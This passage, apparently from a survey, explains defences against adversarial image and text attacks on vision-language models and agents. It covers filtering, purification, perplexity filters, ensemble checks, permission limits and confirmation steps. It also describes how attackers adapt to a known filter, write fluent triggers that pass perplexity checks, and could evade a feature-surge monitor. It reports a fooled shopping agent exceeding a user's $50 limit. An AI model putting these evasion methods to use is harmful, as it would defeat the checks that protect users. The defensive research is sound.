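| JPEG, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median of nearby pixels | 78% | 64% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 62% | 56% |

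Yuan and colleagues found that a light blur gave much more protection, reducing their attack's success on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to single digits. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success, while Yuan and colleagues required more than 0.5. A blurred attack may still convey enough of the target's general theme to meet the lower threshold.

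Commercial services probably already resize or compress uploaded pictures. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of their pictures through the web interfaces of three chatbots, 92% still fooled the models. The average in their main tests was 79%, so they may have picked unusually strong examples, but the services' processing evidently did not stop the attack.

#### The cost on ordinary pictures

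A filter that removes perturbations can also remove information the model needs. *SteeringFrames* (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 265 questions about ordinary pictures. A mild blur suppressed an attack that was not designed to survive processing, and the model's accuracy stayed at 70%. Suppressing a sturdier attack took either a heavier blur, which lowered accuracy to 64%, or much stronger compression, which lowered it to 60%.

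*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks that changed how confident models were in their answers. Fairly strong JPEG compression left 38% to 76% of the attacker's influence in place and corrupted 3% to 36% of the models' own answers.

Agents are particularly sensitive to such losses because a decision may depend on a price or a few words in a large screenshot. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Many purifiers shrink every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their generative model expects. On questions about text in photographs, this shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points even without an attack. Cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by only 4.0 points.

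The lower figure came from cleaning each picture 20 times and taking a majority vote over the agent's answers. Purification is random, so each cleaned copy differs slightly. At 1.4 seconds per copy, this adds about 28 seconds to every question. Averaging the scores from four copies was faster but lost 10.8 points.

Lin and colleagues also simulated shop pages with five products, on which the attacker altered the photograph of one of the wrong products. The perturbations were visible, at up to 64/255, and some were designed to survive compression and resizing. With purification, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the 60 attacked pages, even though the researchers scored each page on the worst of eight perturbations. With simple filters that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than purification did, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%. With extreme JPEG compression it chose correctly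 on 68.3%, but accuracy on clean pages fell by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for purification. This is good evidence that purification works against an attacker who knows which model the agent uses but does not know about the purifier.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attack images may fail against new ones designed to evade it. If a service applies a filter T to every picture, an attacker who knows this can search for the perturbation δ that maximises J(θ, T(x + δ), y) instead of J(θ, x + δ, y), and so find one that still works after filtering. If the filter is random, the attacker can average over many runs. If it involves rounding, as JPEG does, they can use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

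Lin and colleagues describe a case from PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on shopping agents. JPEG compression, which takes little computation, cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the researchers included compression in the attack's search, the success rate rose again to 53.3%. Compression still made the attack harder, but by much less than the first test suggested.

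An attacker does not need to know the exact settings a system uses to process pictures. When Lin and colleagues compressed pictures more heavily than the attack had been designed to withstand, the agent answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Adding an attack designed for a wider range of compression levels lowered this to 58.5%. Jia and colleagues built changes in brightness and colour balance into their search because they expected commercial services to process pictures in ways outsiders cannot inspect.

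Even a test with an informed attacker can mislead if the search for attacks is poor. Some defences make gradients useless without removing the weakness, so a standard search fails and the model seems robust. Lin and colleagues checked for this by running the search for three times as many steps to see whether it had stopped improving, and by confirming that accuracy did not rise when they raised the attacker's perturbation limit. A higher limit still allows every smaller perturbation, so a rise in accuracy would mean that the search was missing attacks. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

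### Spotting suspicious inputs

Gibberish is easier to detect than a faint perturbation because a language model can measure how unusual a text is. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ).

Each p is the probability that the model assigned to token tᵢ given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

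Measuring the perplexity of a whole text can miss a short trigger. Suppose the ordinary tokens in a review have an average log-probability of −3, which gives a perplexity of about 20, and each of the three tokens in a nonsense trigger has a log-probability of −9. The trigger alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding it to 97 ordinary tokens raises the review's perplexity only from about 20 to 24. Measuring short stretches separately would expose the trigger, but it would also flag unusual names, serial numbers, computer code and spelling mistakes.

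Perplexity filters are even less effective against fluent triggers, because perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not whether it is harmful. A filter is unlikely to reject a common word such as "nobody", although adding it made one sentence-comparison model fail on nearly every entailment example. Attackers can also penalise improbable text in their search to find triggers that are both effective and ordinary. In 2020, Song and colleagues produced natural-looking triggers that were harder to detect.

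For images, a service could compare the answers of several encoders or complete models and investigate any disagreement. This should catch perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit the faults of one network, but attacks designed to transfer between models are harder to catch. The search in Nie and colleagues' O-Attack favours images on which several encoders agree, so a comparison may reveal no disagreement.

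If an attack fooled each of three models 80% of the time and its failures were independent, it would fool all three about 51% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a picture that fools one model is more likely to fool another. Most transfer studies report success on one model at a time, so they do not show how many attacks a comparison of the models' descriptions would catch. Models also describe ordinary pictures differently, so a strict comparison would raise many false alarms.

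Another defence, SmoothVLM, runs one model on several randomly altered copies of the same picture and takes the majority answer. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), it was the most effective of five defences in most settings. It reduced the success rate of the paper's attack to below 5% on two collections of photographs and below 10% on pictures containing text. However, it requires several runs of the model for each picture, and an attacker who knows about the copies can try to make a perturbation that works on most of them.

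### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Since no filter catches everything, designers can assume that an agent will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can do when that happens. These restrictions have to operate outside the model. In Qian and Kang's shopping study, the attack still succeeded 68% of the time when the customer's instructions set a $50 spending limit, because the model under attack was also applying the limit. A payment system that refused any charge above $50 would have blocked all of those purchases, since the expensive items cost at least $200.

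Limiting an agent's permissions also protects data. A coding agent cannot leak a password that it has no permission to read, and an agent that can send messages only to approved addresses cannot email files to a stranger. These limits work whether the attacker used a perturbation, white text on a white page or an ordinary sentence, which is a considerable advantage over defences designed for one kind of input. They also make agents less useful, because people want agents that can read their files and act on their behalf.

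Confirmation steps keep more of the agent's usefulness by asking the user before a purchase, a deletion or a message to someone new. The request has to show facts from a source other than the model's reading of the picture. If a fooled agent asks only "Buy the basic option?", the user may well agree, but a price taken directly from the shop's database would reveal the problem. Frequent requests train people to approve without reading, so designers should reserve them for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

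Neither measure helps when a system relies on the model's judgement, as in content moderation. Nie and colleagues asked two commercial models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking scenes. Averaged over the four categories, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of such pictures before O-Attack altered them and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A moderation system that publishes whatever the model approves has no later check for these errors unless a person reviews the pictures.

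### Whether interpretability helps

If researchers can find the pattern a model relies on, they may be able to remove it without retraining the whole model or degrading every input. This has worked in a few cases. Tang and colleagues repaired most glitch tokens by splitting the same text differently, and Ben-Tov and colleagues made optimised suffixes much less effective by weakening the model's attention to them.

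In both cases, the researchers knew which tokens or connections to change. Defenders rarely know this for image perturbations. A monitor could check for the surge in active features that Gorton and Lewis saw during many-step attacks, but it would miss one-step attacks, which caused no such surge. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also penalize active features when searching for a perturbation.

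Adversarial training may make models easier to interpret, which would help people detect and remove these inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their CLIP embeddings. They recovered 34.4% of the words with the original encoder and 46.4% with the adversarially trained one, though mostly in the wrong order. The adversarially trained encoder's embeddings therefore seem to correspond more closely to words a person would recognise. Nobody has yet used this improvement to find and remove an unreadable pattern from a commercial vision-language model. The successful repairs so far concern particular tokens and suffixes in open models.
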